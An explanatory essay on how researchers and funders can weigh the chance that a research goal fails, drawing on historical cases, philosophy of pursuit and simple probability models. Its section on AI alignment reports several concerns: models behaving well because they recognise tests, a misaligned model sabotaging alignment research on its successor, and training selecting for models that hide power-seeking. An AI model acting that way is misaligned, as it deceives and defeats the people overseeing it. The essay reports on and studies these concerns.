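# Research goals that may fail: how a field should weigh the chance that its main aim is never reached

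## The ways a research goal can fail

A research goal is a result that people try to get without knowing whether they can. Many goals fail because they are impossible, because they need a method that nobody has thought of yet, or because they come within reach only after the need for them has passed. Researchers and funders need some way to judge the chance of failure while the work is going on, so that they can decide what to work on and when to give up. This is an old problem in the history and philosophy of science, and it has recently become pressing in AI safety, where researchers disagree about how hard the field's central goal is and how long they have to reach it.

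A *research programme* is a body of work that several people carry on over years, with a shared main goal and shared assumptions about how to reach it. The *main goal* is the result the programme exists to achieve. An *approach* is one way to reach that goal, and it can fail while the goal stays reachable. A *by-product* is a useful result other than the main goal. The main goal usually also has a *purpose*, which is what people want the result for. In the American programme to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, the main goal was a working weapon, enriched uranium and plutonium were two approaches, and the original purpose was to deter Germany from using a bomb of its own. What engineers learned about running nuclear reactors was a by-product.

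A programme can end with no result because the goal is impossible or the approach is wrong. It can also produce the result it promised and still fail, if the result is no longer needed by then or does not serve its purpose.

### An impossible goal

Greek geometers wanted a procedure for drawing a square with exactly the same area as a given circle, in a finite number of steps, using only a compass and an unmarked straightedge. Hippocrates of Chios squared a lune, a crescent between two circular arcs, which gave some hope that the circle could be squared too.

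It is impossible to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a compass and straightedge. A circle of radius 1 has area π, so the square needs a side of length √π. Starting from a unit length, compass and straightedge can produce only lengths obtained from whole numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and taking square roots. Every such length is a root of a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, and if √π were such a root, π would be too. In 1882, Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that π is not a root of any such equation. Mathematicians had known for decades that such a proof would settle the problem.

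More than two thousand years of attempts had therefore failed for a reason that no amount of skill could have changed. Some people kept trying even after the proof. In 1897 the Indiana legislature considered a bill, written by a physician and amateur mathematician, that rested on a supposed squaring of the circle. Lindemann's result is quite narrow, though, and anyone content with a close approximation can draw one. Proofs of impossibility are rare outside mathematics, so most researchers who suspect that their goal is impossible never find out for certain.

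### The wrong approach

Gravitational waves are small distortions of spacetime that travel outwards from events such as the merger of two black holes. In the late 1950s the physicist Joseph Weber began trying to detect them with resonant bars, heavy aluminium cylinders that would vibrate when a wave passed. In 1969 he announced that two detectors about 1,000 km apart had picked up signals at the same times. About ten groups tried and failed to repeat the finding, according to *The Past, Present and Future of the Resonant-Mass Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2010). *Terrestrial Laser Interferometers* (2021) reports that by the mid-1970s some of these groups had built significantly more sensitive detectors than Weber's and still detected nothing.

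Physicists measure the effect of a gravitational wave as a strain, the change in an object's length divided by that length. Weber's bar could register strains of about 10⁻¹⁶, which in a bar a metre long is a change in length well under the width of a proton. *Searches for Gravitational Waves from Binary Neutron Stars* (2007) estimates that a realistic chance of detection requires about five orders of magnitude more sensitivity. Bars also respond only to signals near their own resonant frequency, as *Gravitational Wave Detection by Interferometry (Ground and Space)* (2011) describes. A laser interferometer, which compares light that has travelled along two perpendicular arms, covers a much broader range. In September 2015 the Advanced LIGO interferometers registered the first wave, from a pair of merging black holes. By 2016 every operating bar project had stopped taking data.

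The mistake is easier to see now than it was then. Physicists drew opposite conclusions from the same failed replications: some came to doubt resonant detectors altogether, while others cooled the bars to suppress thermal noise and pressed on, as *Primordial backgrounds of relic gravitons* (2019) recounts. The second group had a case. *Gravitational wave astronomy*, a review from 1999, noted that bars had until very recently been better than the existing interferometers at picking up broadband bursts. A funder in 1990 who simply backed the instrument with the better performance on such bursts would have backed the bars. The argument for interferometers rested on how far a larger one could improve, which is a harder thing to measure. (Weber's claim, wrong as it almost certainly was, also drew in the groups that founded the field.)

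### A result that comes too late

In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who led the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that Germany might drop fission bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. He assumed, without any intelligence from Germany, that German physicists knew what American physicists knew and had started earlier.

The Germans knew much of it but judged the odds differently. By the end of 1942 they thought that an attempt to build a bomb would probably fail, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, and they never built up an industrial programme. British intelligence had concluded by the end of 1943 that the German work was not progressing toward a bomb, but General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this as final while definite possibilities remained open. In November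 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of an Allied mission that followed the advancing troops, found documents in Strasbourg that he considered irrefutable. In his later account, quoted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*, he pointed out that this was eight months before the first American test. The test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

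The Manhattan Project succeeded completely as physics and engineering, but it finished too late for its original purpose, which was to deter Hitler. *Rotblat Account* explains that the physicist Joseph Rotblat had worked on the bomb for that reason. He left Los Alamos before Christmas 1944 because the reason no longer existed. His colleagues stayed, and the project continued with a different purpose, the use of the bomb against Japan. So whether a result is late depends on what people want it for, and that can change while the daily work stays the same.

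### A goal reached without the benefit

When Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon began to write programs that solved problems, they were after a theory of the mind. Their theory was to "explain how human problem solving takes place", as Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958), in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, put it. Chess looked like an ideal test. People regarded it as a summit of human reasoning, and its rules were simple enough to formalize. Newell and Simon valued chess programs only so far as these were a deliberate attempt to simulate human thought, writes the historian of computing Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*

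In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described two kinds of chess program. One kind would follow only promising lines of play, as strong human players do. The other would examine every line to a fixed depth, score the positions at the end, and work backwards on the assumption that each side always picks its best move, a procedure called "minimax". Shannon preferred the selective kind but worked out only the exhaustive kind in detail. Minimax programs were easy to write and hard to break, and they played better on faster computers. Chess had tournaments and numerical ratings, so everyone could see the improvement. After a minimax program won the first American computer championships in the early 1970s, programmers almost completely abandoned the alternatives.

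On 11 May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. It evaluated 200 million positions a second. Psychologists had meanwhile found that human players rarely look more than one or two moves ahead and rely on recognizing patterns. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, complained that the field had behaved like geneticists who spend their careers breeding fruit flies for racing and end up mainly with "very fast fruit flies".

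Ensmenger largely sides with the critics, who arguably give computer chess too little credit. It showed that a machine can play superb chess without anything like human thought, which surprised people who had expected otherwise, although it didn't explain how people think. Ensmenger also reported a hope that Go, which resists exhaustive search, would be a better test. Programs have since mastered Go, but AlphaGo Zero did it by playing millions of games against itself, a process that Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* describes as alien to human cognition.

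### What "no result yet" leaves open

In 1880 nobody had squared the circle, in 1943 nobody had built an atomic bomb, and in 1975 nobody had confirmed a gravitational wave and no computer was chess champion. The lack of a result would not have distinguished these goals from one another, and neither would signs of progress. Geometers had squared some crescent shapes called lunes, bar-shaped gravitational-wave detectors grew more sensitive each decade, and the ratings of chess programs kept rising.

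Yet the sensible response differs from case to case. A mathematician who suspects that a goal is impossible should look for a proof of that, or settle for an approximation. The physicists needed to keep their goal and change the instrument. The bomb scientists needed to keep asking whether there was still anything in Germany to deter, since no experiment at Los Alamos could tell them. The chess programmers needed to check, long before the championship, whether stronger programs were also better models of human play. Doubling the staff might have helped the bomb project, but it would not have helped anyone square the circle, and it would have produced Deep Blue sooner without making it any more like a person.

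A funder can use simple probability to work out how much to infer from a period without results. A *prior* is the probability someone gives a claim before seeing a piece of evidence, and a *posterior* is the probability afterwards. To calculate the posterior, multiply the prior by the chance of seeing that evidence if the claim were true, then divide by the sum of these products over all the rival claims, including this one. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a sound approach yields a result within any ten years with probability 0.6, that an unsound one never does, and that the first ten years bring no result.

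| State of affairs | Prior | Chance of ten years with no result | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal impossible | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 2/7 (0.29) |
| Goal possible, approach unsound | 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 3/7 (0.43) |
| Goal possible, approach sound | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 2/7 (0.29) |

The funder should now trust the approach much less. But the odds that the goal is impossible rather than the approach unsound are still two to three, because a lack of results is equally likely in either case. Only a different kind of evidence can change those odds, such as a proof or a calculation like the one that showed how far Weber's bars fell short.

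The next step depends on *expected value*, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose success is worth 100 and ten years of work cost 10. At the outset, the approach had an expected value of 0.5 × 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 20. After ten years without success, it is 2/7 × 0.6 × 100 − 10, or about 7. Suppose there is also a second approach, which has an even chance of being sound if the goal is possible. Its expected value is 5/7 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 100 − 10, or about 11. The funder should keep the goal but switch to the second approach, even though the goal looks less likely to be possible than it did ten years ago.

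Lateness and hollow success reduce the value of 100 used in this sum. If there is an even chance that the result will come too late for its purpose or fail to serve it, success is worth only 50 on average. The old approach then loses about 1.4 and the new one gains about 0.7, so even the new one is barely worth pursuing. A funder who considers only the probability of getting the result will miss this drop in value.

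### AI alignment

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. People can mostly check present systems by reading what a model wrote or did, finding the faults and training them away. This is harder when systems are more capable than the people overseeing them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, illustrated the difficulty with chess in *Anthropic core views on AI safety* (2023): a grandmaster easily detects a novice's bad moves, but a novice can hardly detect a grandmaster's. The goal may also have a deadline, because companies keep building more capable models whether or not alignment research keeps pace. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, warned in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that developers have started to automate AI research itself, so capabilities might improve much faster and leave little time for alignment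 work. His colleague Evan Hubinger wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that even AI systems doing alignment research might need a while to find the answers, and developers in a race might not have that long.

Researchers disagree about how hard the goal is, even inside Anthropic. Leike thinks it "increasingly looks solvable". His main evidence comes from automated audits, in which one AI agent tries to draw a model into misbehaving and another judges the transcript. Anthropic's models improved a great deal on these audits between May and November 2025. A model might behave well because it recognizes a test, though Leike guesses that this effect is minor. His team found and removed training data that had encouraged such recognition in one model, which ended up both less aware of tests and less misaligned. He also calls the audits very imperfect, and says that researchers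 are still working "on easy mode" while they can understand what the models do.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger uses a scale of difficulty that runs from trivial through the steam engine and the Apollo programme to P versus NP, a famous open problem in computer science. He thinks it is still quite possible that alignment is as hard as Apollo, because the evidence so far comes from models that people can check. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who according to Transformer quit his AI safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work, disagreed in the comments. He argued that each aligned model can help supervise a successor that is only slightly more capable, and that people can learn from failures along the way. Hubinger answered that a misaligned model could sabotage the research on its successor, in which case nobody would notice the failure they were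 supposed to learn from.

At the beginning of 2024, Hubinger gave a 5–10% chance of catastrophe from models that become misaligned just by learning to predict text. He lowered that to 1–5% after watching this kind of training scale up without producing such misalignment. He had put 20–25% on another danger, that long training on tasks such as running a business would select for models that seek power and hide it. He still considers this danger the most worrying, because developers have done too little training of this kind for the problem to appear.

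## Pursuing a goal without believing it will succeed

The better approach in the funder's calculation above had only about a one-in-five chance of giving a result within ten years (5/7 × 0.5 × 0.6 ≈ 0.21), but the funder could reasonably pay for it while expecting it to fail. The philosopher of science Larry Laudan allowed for this attitude in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) by distinguishing between accepting a theory and pursuing it. To *accept* a theory is to treat it as if it were true. Fischer (2025), in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, illustrates acceptance with researchers deciding whether a medicine is safe enough to give to a volunteer. To *pursue* a theory is to work on it, and Laudan noticed that scientists often pursue theories that are plainly less worthy of belief than their rivals.

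Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, take their description of pursuit from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. Pursuing an idea means stating it precisely, relating it to other ideas, applying it in new areas, working out its consequences and testing them. A researcher can do all this without believing that the idea is true, or even probable. An idea is *pursuit-worthy* if it deserves this work.

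Belief and pursuit also follow different rules. *String Theory, Non-Empirical Theory Assessment, and the Context of Pursuit* (Cabrera, 2018) points out that people can't usually decide to believe something, but they can decide to apply for a grant. It would be irrational to believe ten mutually exclusive hypotheses, but sensible to test all ten to eliminate nine. A researcher can even pursue an idea that is still too vague to be true or false. (Cabrera uses "acceptance" for a commitment to work on a theory, which is nearly the reverse of Laudan's usage.) Whether someone can sincerely try to reach a goal while believing they will fail is a separate question.

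### Why anyone starts a new programme

The distinction solves a puzzle about new ideas. Suppose that:

1. A rational researcher works only on whatever is most likely to succeed.
2. A new programme nearly always looks less likely to succeed than an established one.

These premises imply that no rational researcher would start a new programme. But every established programme was once new, so either its founders were irrational or one of the premises is false. Laudan later called this the "innovation problem" in a paper with Rachel Laudan.

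The second premise is hard to deny. An established programme has solved problems for years, while its rival may have a few promising results and some obvious faults.

The first premise, that programmes should be ranked by their probability of success, is wrong because it leaves out how much success would be worth, how much the work would cost, and how much one more researcher would add. Anyone who followed it consistently would give up research to check long additions, because that work is far more likely to succeed.

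Cabrera's more radical reason for rejecting it is that scientists sensibly work on ideas they know to be false. General relativity and quantum mechanics contradict each other in their present forms, so they cannot both be true, yet physicists work on both. One model of how the ocean takes up heat assumes that the ocean is infinitely deep. A rule that allowed people to pursue only theories with, for example, at least a 10% chance of being true would forbid a good deal of ordinary science.

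A defender of the rule could answer that physicists work on these theories because they hope to eventually get something true out of them, and that seems right. The relevant chance is the chance that the work produces something worthwhile, which can be high even when the starting idea is certainly false. Cabrera's examples therefore count against requiring a minimum probability of truth, but they don't show that researchers can ignore their odds of success.

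Laudan proposed that scientists should accept the research tradition that has solved the most problems, weighted by importance, and pursue the one that is solving them fastest. Suppose an established tradition has solved 200 equally important problems and solves two more a year, while a new one has solved 12 and solves six more a year. At these rates the new tradition would take 47 years to catch up, but by Laudan's rule scientists should start working on it now.

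The rule can't be used to decide whether to begin a programme, however, because a programme that hasn't begun has no speed. Speed can also mislead. Minimax chess programs improved faster than their rivals, but the improvement led away from the theory of human thought that Newell and Simon wanted. In *(Mis)Understanding scientific disagreement*, Lichtenstein (2021) treats speed as one consideration among several, based on cases from astronomy, geology and biology. Scientists also choose a programme because they think its questions matter more or its methods are better. Lichtenstein argues that many disputes that seem to be about which theory is better now are really about which one to work on next.

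### Peirce's economy of research

The American philosopher and scientist Charles Sanders Peirce approached the problem as an economist would. His "Note on the Theory of the Economy of Research" (1879) considers how to divide limited time and money among several investigations. According to Mapping Ignorance's *The Grand Bazaar of Wisdom (2)* (2013), Peirce's answer was that the total benefit is greatest when every problem has the same "economic urgency", his term for the benefit of the next unit of spending. Otherwise, moving money from a less urgent problem to a more urgent one would increase the total. If Uᵢ(cᵢ) is the knowledge gained by spending cᵢ on project i, the best division of a fixed budget makes the slopes U′ᵢ(cᵢ) equal across all funded projects.

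The rule depends on diminishing returns, which Peirce thought were normal. In *§23. Economy of Research*, he wrote that as information becomes more complete, its value rises ever more slowly and its cost ever faster. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who revived Peirce's work in the 1970s, suggested that the number of important findings in a science grows only as the square root of the total. A field with 10,000 findings would then have 100 important ones, and would need another 30,000 to get the next 100.

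Suppose a funder has six teams to divide between two projects (the numbers are invented). The established project has a 1/2 chance of being sound, and the new one has a 1/5 chance. An unsound project reveals nothing, but the new project, if sound, would reveal more than the established one.

| Team added | Established project: gain if sound | Expected gain | New project: gain if sound | Expected gain |
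|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 24 | 12 | 45 | 9 |
| 2nd | 14 | 7 | 30 | 6 |
| 3rd | 8 | 4 | 20 | 4 |
| 4th | 6 | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| 5th | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 6th | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

A funder who backs only the likelier project puts all six teams on the established one and can expect a gain of 29. A funder who follows Peirce puts each team where it adds the most, so each project gets three teams and the total expected gain is 42. The new project doesn't have the higher expected gain in any row, but its first team adds much more than a fourth team would add to the established project.

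Probability still matters. If the new project's chance of being sound falls to 1/20, its first team adds 2.25, and it gets one team out of six. At 1/50 the first team adds only 0.9, and the funder should assign it no team. There is no fixed probability below which a project stops being worth pursuing, because the cut-off depends on what the team could do elsewhere.

The rule fails when the gains come all at once. Peirce later acknowledged that the first additions to knowledge in a field cost more than they return. Half a uranium plant would not have given the Manhattan Project half the deterrent value of a bomb. If the new project's first five teams added nothing to its expected gain and the sixth added 60, a funder adding one team at a time would never start it, even though giving it all six teams would beat the 42. In such cases the funder has to compare whole plans.

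At the end of his Note, Peirce remarked that the economics are "entirely different" for an investigator who wants personal distinction instead of truth. A project can therefore be worth pursuing for one person and not for another. In *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit*, Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer say that pursuing something is rational only if it serves a given set of goals, and they distinguish an individual's goals from a community's. By the end of 1944, work on the bomb no longer served Rotblat's goal, but it still served his colleagues'. Šešelja and colleagues add that the most promising project may not belong to the best affordable combination. If one excellent theory would use up the whole budget, a funder may do better to support a cheaper one that is equally good, along with a slightly weaker one.

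### Estimating what a project is worth

Someone still has to supply the numbers in such a table, or at least an order of preference. Duerr and Fischer propose a way to do this for theories, which they call the *virtue-economic account*. They weigh the benefits and drawbacks of pursuing an idea by the theoretical virtues it can reasonably be expected to have once developed, such as agreement with observation, explanatory power and coherence with other knowledge. Assessors who know the science rank these virtues and decide how much of one they would give up for another, though they usually can't turn the result into a number.

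Duerr and Fischer require assessors to make trade-offs that agree with their judgements of other cases, especially clear ones. An assessor who rejects a new theory because nobody knows the mechanism behind it should ask whether the same rule would have led geologists to ignore continental drift when Alfred Wegener proposed it. If that seems wrong, the assessor must change the rule or explain how the cases differ. Two competent people can do all this and still disagree because they value simplicity and scope to different degrees, so the account works better as a check on careless judgement than as a way to settle disputes.

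It also suits theories better than instruments. Fischer assesses experiments by the knowledge to be gained, the likelihood of gaining it, and feasibility, which includes the cost. The first two together give the *expected epistemic gain*, which is expected value counted in knowledge. One experiment is better than another if it has a higher expected gain at the same cost, or the same expected gain at a lower cost. If it has a higher expected gain but also a higher cost, someone has to judge whether the extra knowledge is worth the extra cost. The cost depends partly on what a laboratory already owns, and it may include moral costs as well as money.

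Fischer uses the debate about future particle colliders to argue that funders should assess the equipment itself as well as the question it is meant to answer. Several machines may be able to answer the same question, and one machine may answer many questions and lead to new ones that nobody had thought of. In the search for gravitational waves, for example, bar detectors and interferometers addressed the same question, so anyone who judged only the question would have had no reason to prefer either.

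Sometimes an experiment is worth doing whichever way it turns out. Physicists argued this for the Large Hadron Collider, the accelerator near Geneva where they found the Higgs boson in 2012. Finding the particle would confirm the accepted explanation of how elementary particles get their mass, and ruling it out would show that physicists needed another. Duerr and Fischer call this a "no-lose theorem". The argument works only if the experiment is sensitive enough for a negative result to be informative. Weber's bar detectors, and the better ones built later, were not sensitive enough, so years without a detection were little evidence about whether gravitational waves existed.

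### String theory

String theory is a good test of the distinction because its supporters have worked on it for decades without being able to check it by experiment. The theory describes the basic constituents of matter as tiny strings whose different vibrations appear as different particles. Physicists first developed it in the late 1960s to explain the force that holds atomic nuclei together, but a better theory replaced it. In 1974 they realized that it might instead unify gravity and the other fundamental forces. Direct tests would need energies several orders of magnitude beyond those of existing accelerators. The theory also has around 10⁵⁰⁰ possible solutions, and nobody knows which of them describes our universe.

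Critics such as the physicist Lee Smolin blamed its popularity partly on groupthink and career pressure. Richard Dawid, a physicist who became a philosopher, replied in *String Theory and the Scientific Method* (2013) that theorists can have good reasons for trusting a theory before any experiment confirms it. He gave three arguments:

- **No alternatives.** Physicists have looked hard for another theory that unifies all the forces and have not found one.
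- **Unexpected coherence.** The theory turned out to explain things that it was not designed to explain, such as the laws governing the entropy of black holes.
- **Track record.** Earlier theories in particle physics that resembled it in relevant ways turned out to be successful.

The Higgs boson is Dawid's best precedent. Physicists were confident that it existed before they found it. In Stockholm University's *To trust or not to trust theories in contemporary cosmology*, Dawid attributes their confidence to arguments of the same kind. Physicists knew of no other satisfactory explanation of particle masses, and the wider theory had already succeeded in a similar situation.

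The first argument can work as a matter of probability. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that string theory has either one undiscovered rival or nine, that these possibilities are equally likely, and that each candidate theory is as likely to be right as any other. String theory then has a probability of 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1/10 = 0.30. Now suppose a long search finds no rival. Such a search would miss a single rival half the time, but all nine only one time in ten. The failed search therefore makes one rival more likely than nine, which raises the probability that string theory is right to about 0.43.

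The size of the increase depends heavily on how good the search was. If the problem is so hard that physicists would miss a single rival 90% of the time and all nine 80% of the time, the probability rises only to about 0.31. The philosopher Tushar Menon made this objection in a seminar abstract published by Stockholm University, arguing that Dawid has to show that his arguments confirm the theory by more than a negligible amount. Carlo Rovelli, a physicist who works on a different approach to quantum gravity, warned more broadly in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation* (2016) that relying too much on such arguments makes science less reliable, and he used string theory as an example.

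Cabrera thinks that both sides have confused reasons to believe a theory with reasons to work on it, and that Dawid's arguments are weak reasons to believe string theory but much better reasons to work on it. If a theory is the only serious candidate, working on it may fix its problems or lead to a different candidate. If it resembles successful theories, the methods that worked for them may work for it too. And if it would explain many unrelated things, finding out whether it is right is worth more effort.

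That last reason cannot always be a reason for belief. Cabrera shows this with the theorem that a claim can never be more probable than something that follows from it. On the usual simplified account, Newton's theory of gravity implies both Galileo's law of falling bodies and Kepler's laws of planetary motion. Newton's theory therefore cannot be more probable than those laws taken together, and its greater breadth gives it more ways to be wrong. Physicists still had good reason to prefer it because it explains much more, which also makes a theory attractive to work on.

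Dawid intended his arguments as reasons to believe a theory, and according to Cabrera, he explicitly called them that at a conference in Munich in 2015. Many string theorists have since become more cautious. According to IAI's *String theory can survive even without empirical evidence*, they often defend their work as worth pursuing without stressing string theory's chances of being correct.

Cabrera's reading is more convincing than Dawid's, but it settles less of the dispute than it might seem to, because Smolin already agreed that string theory was worth pursuing. He thought it got too much of the field's attention, which raises the question of whether one more physicist should work on it. The argument from no alternatives does little to answer that. If nearly everyone works on strings, few people are looking for alternatives, so their failure to find one is weak evidence for string theory.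 The shortage of people looking is also a reason to fund the search. Dawid's arguments are still somewhat relevant to the decision, since even a small increase in the probability that string theory is right raises the expected gain from working on it.

### Whether anyone can judge in advance

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend thought that nobody could find substantial criteria for what to pursue, a challenge Jamie Shaw took up in 2022. In *Pursuitworthiness in the scheme of futures*, Virmajoki (2023) argues that finding such criteria is difficult because every proposed criterion depends on the future. Philosophers have suggested clarity, explanatory power, the ability to unify different fields and the ability to handle outstanding problems. These are useful signs only if programmes that have them tend to do well later, and nobody can reliably predict how science will develop.

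Virmajoki proposes mapping several possible futures instead of looking for a single prediction. A funder can then ask which futures each criterion would prepare science for. For example, supporting work on an alternative theory makes sense if the accepted one may run into a crisis, but wastes money if no crisis comes. This approach exposes hidden assumptions, but Virmajoki deliberately leaves aside how likely each future is. Funders have to consider likelihood, because almost any project is useful in some possible future and the budget will cover only a few.

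A better reply to Shaw is that criteria can be useful without picking winners. Fischer's comparisons show that a funder should not pay more for the same expected gain. Cabrera adds that nobody should pursue a theory whose equations would take ten million years to write down. After Lindemann's 1882 proof that squaring the circle with compass and straightedge is impossible, no sensible criterion could have supported further attempts. These rules leave many choices open, and Feyerabend may well be right that there is no general formula for choosing among them. But researchers usually have reasons for their hunches, and other people can examine those reasons even if they apply only to one field at one time.

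Penn and Bauer (2025), in *Judging the Worth of Pursuing*, think that funders should keep adjusting their support according to how responsive a project is, instead of judging it once. A project should respond to new observations, as Ptolemaic astronomy did and pseudoscientific claims that the Earth is at the centre do not. It should also respond to other models under development and to changes in how people will use its results, for which they give examples from epidemiology and climate science. They suggest placing philosophers of science inside projects to make these assessments.

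Rotblat's colleagues neglected the third kind of response when Germany stopped being a threat. The first kind is a less reliable guide, since the chess programmers responded to every tournament and still moved away from their original goal. A project can react quickly to evidence about the wrong thing, so a funder needs to know the project's main goal before judging how well it responds.

Constant adjustment also has a drawback. A particle collider can shape a field's work for decades, and a funder who reconsiders it every year might cancel it before it produces any results. Imre Lakatos, another philosopher of science, even thought that staying with a declining programme could be rational. Peirce's later advice on spending a research fund was a compromise. He wrote that projects with trained people and working equipment should continue for as long as they have both, and that most of the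 new money should go to opening new fields.

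## Estimating the chance of success when the difficulty is unknown

The funder's calculations so far have relied on convenient figures, such as a 0.6 chance that a sound approach gives a result within ten years. For many goals, nobody can supply such a figure because nobody knows even roughly how much work is needed. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, gave the examples of building an economical fusion reactor, proving or disproving Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes), and describing human values concretely. Giving every child a laptop is also hard, but someone could estimate the cost fairly well.

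Funders still have to choose. They can work out what their ignorance implies, or they can look at how often similar work has succeeded.

### Ignorance about orders of magnitude

The *difficulty* of a problem, written D, is the total effort needed to solve it. Cotton-Barratt assumes that any effort below D achieves nothing and that an effort of D solves the whole problem. Effort can be measured in dollars, researcher-years or any other resource.

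He means problems so unfamiliar that nobody should be more than about 30% confident that D lies between any given number and ten times that number. Chris Olah's scale from trivial to P versus NP, which his colleague Evan Hubinger applied to AI alignment, expresses this kind of uncertainty. Someone this uncertain can choose x, the least effort that might be enough, and y, the most the problem might need, and treat every factor of ten in between as equally likely. D is then as likely to lie between 10 and 100 researcher-years as between 1,000 and 10,000. Statisticians call this a *log-uniform* distribution.

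On a logarithmic scale the range from x to y has length ln(y/x), where ln is the natural logarithm. Researchers who have spent z have covered ln(z/x) of it, so their chance of having succeeded by then is:

ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

If x is 10 researcher-years and y is 10,000, the chance of success is 1/3 by 100 researcher-years and 2/3 by 1,000. Each doubling of total effort adds ln 2 / ln 1,000, or about 10 percentage points.

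A funder who arrives later also knows that the first z units of effort have failed. Seen from the start, the chance that success comes with the next unit is the slope of the formula, 1/(z ln(y/x)). The chance of getting as far as z without success is the part of the range still uncovered, ln(y/z)/ln(y/x). Dividing the slope by this gives the chance that the next unit succeeds, given that everything before it failed:

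1 / (z(ln y − ln z))

After 100 fruitless researcher-years that is 1/(100 × 4.6), or about 0.2% for the next one.

### When the goal may be impossible

These formulas make success certain by the time effort reaches y. In Cotton-Barratt's follow-up essay, he allows for problems that may have no solution by including a probability of success below 1. Let q be the probability, before any work begins, that the goal is impossible. An impossible goal always produces failure, and a possible one produces failure up to z with probability ln(y/z)/ln(y/x). By the same rule that the funder used earlier, the probability that the goal is impossible becomes:

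q / (q + (1 − q) ln(y/z)/ln(y/x))

With q = 0.2 and the same x and y, the figures change as follows.

| Researcher-years spent without success | Chance that the goal is impossible | Chance that the next doubling of effort succeeds | Average chance per researcher-year in that doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 8% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 27% | 11% | 0.11% |
| 1,000 | 43% | 17% | 0.017% |
| 5,000 | 71% | 29% | 0.006% |

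The goal looks less and less possible while the next doubling looks more and more promising, which may seem odd. In *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) tested whether people expect this. They asked 61 students to imagine looking for a letter that has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers, and an equal chance of being in each drawer. After four empty drawers, the chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen to 67%, but the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 17%. After seven, both chances are 33%. Each student answered one problem about the desk and a matching one about waiting for a late bus, one on the overall chance and the other on the chance at the next step. Only 12 students had the overall chance falling and the next-step chance rising, and none got all the numbers right.

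It helps to picture ten drawers, two of them locked, with the letter equally likely to be in any of the ten. Each time the searcher opens an empty drawer, every remaining drawer becomes more likely to hold the letter, including the locked two. When Falk and colleagues described the desk this way to another 54 students, a third got the numbers right.

In the research example, each doubling of effort corresponds to a drawer. There are about ten doublings between 10 and 10,000 researcher-years, each with an 8% chance of success at the outset, and the 20% chance of impossibility is equivalent to two and a half locked drawers. But each new drawer takes as much work to open as all the earlier effort combined. Between 100 and 1,000 researcher-years, the chance that the next doubling succeeds grows by about half while the work it requires grows tenfold, so the chance of success per researcher-year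 falls to less than a sixth of what it was.

A researcher who thinks the programme is closer than ever to a result and a funder who thinks its prospects have worsened could both be right. The researcher is thinking about the next major effort, and the funder is thinking about what each year's salary buys.

### How much depends on the guessed limit

Nobody knows y either. Here is the same example with different guesses.

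| Guess for y (researcher-years) | Impossible, after 100 | Next doubling succeeds, after 100 | Impossible, after 1,000 | Next doubling succeeds, after 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 33% | 20% | 100% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 27% | 11% | 43% | 17% |
| 100,000 | 25% | 8% | 33% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 24% | 6% | 29% | 7% |

After 100 researcher-years, the guess for y matters surprisingly little. Raising y a thousandfold, from 1,000 to a million, cuts the chance of success in the next doubling from 20% to 6%. Cotton-Barratt points out that this is because the formula depends on y only through its logarithm.

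The guess for y matters far more once effort gets close to it. Someone who chose 1,000 would have to conclude, after 1,000 researcher-years without success, that the goal was certainly impossible. That certainty would come entirely from the guess, and a sensible person would raise y instead. The limit also distorts the version without q, where the chance of success per researcher-year falls until effort reaches about 3,700, then rises without bound because success has to arrive before 10,000. Cotton-Barratt uses a range with sharp cutoffs only to approximate a smooth, hump-shaped distribution. In his illustration the two stay within about a factor of two across the middle of the range, and people should use the formula only there.

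We can also drop the upper limit. If the probability that D exceeds z is (x/z)^α, where α describes how easy such problems tend to be, D has a *Pareto distribution*, and the chance that the next unit of effort succeeds is α/z. Each doubling of effort has the same chance of success, 1 − 2^(−α), however many doublings have failed. With α = 0.22, which matches the log-uniform formula at 100 researcher-years, that chance is about 14%. Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen proposed this distribution for the difficulty of building general-purpose AI. Without a q, the Pareto distribution also makes success certain in the end, and most people would find an upper limit easier to guess than α.

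Neither distribution suits a problem when people know something definite about its difficulty. If a project includes 1,000 units of routine work as well as its unknown part, D cannot be below 1,000 and may well be just above it. If a slow method would certainly work after 100,000 units of work, the only open question is whether there is a quicker one. Researchers can also often see that no breakthrough is near. For example, spending another $100 on fusion today will not produce fusion power today, whatever the value of α/z.

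Partial progress can be misleading. Researchers may have answered nine of a problem's ten sub-questions, but if the tenth holds nearly all the difficulty, counting answered questions would greatly underestimate the remaining work.

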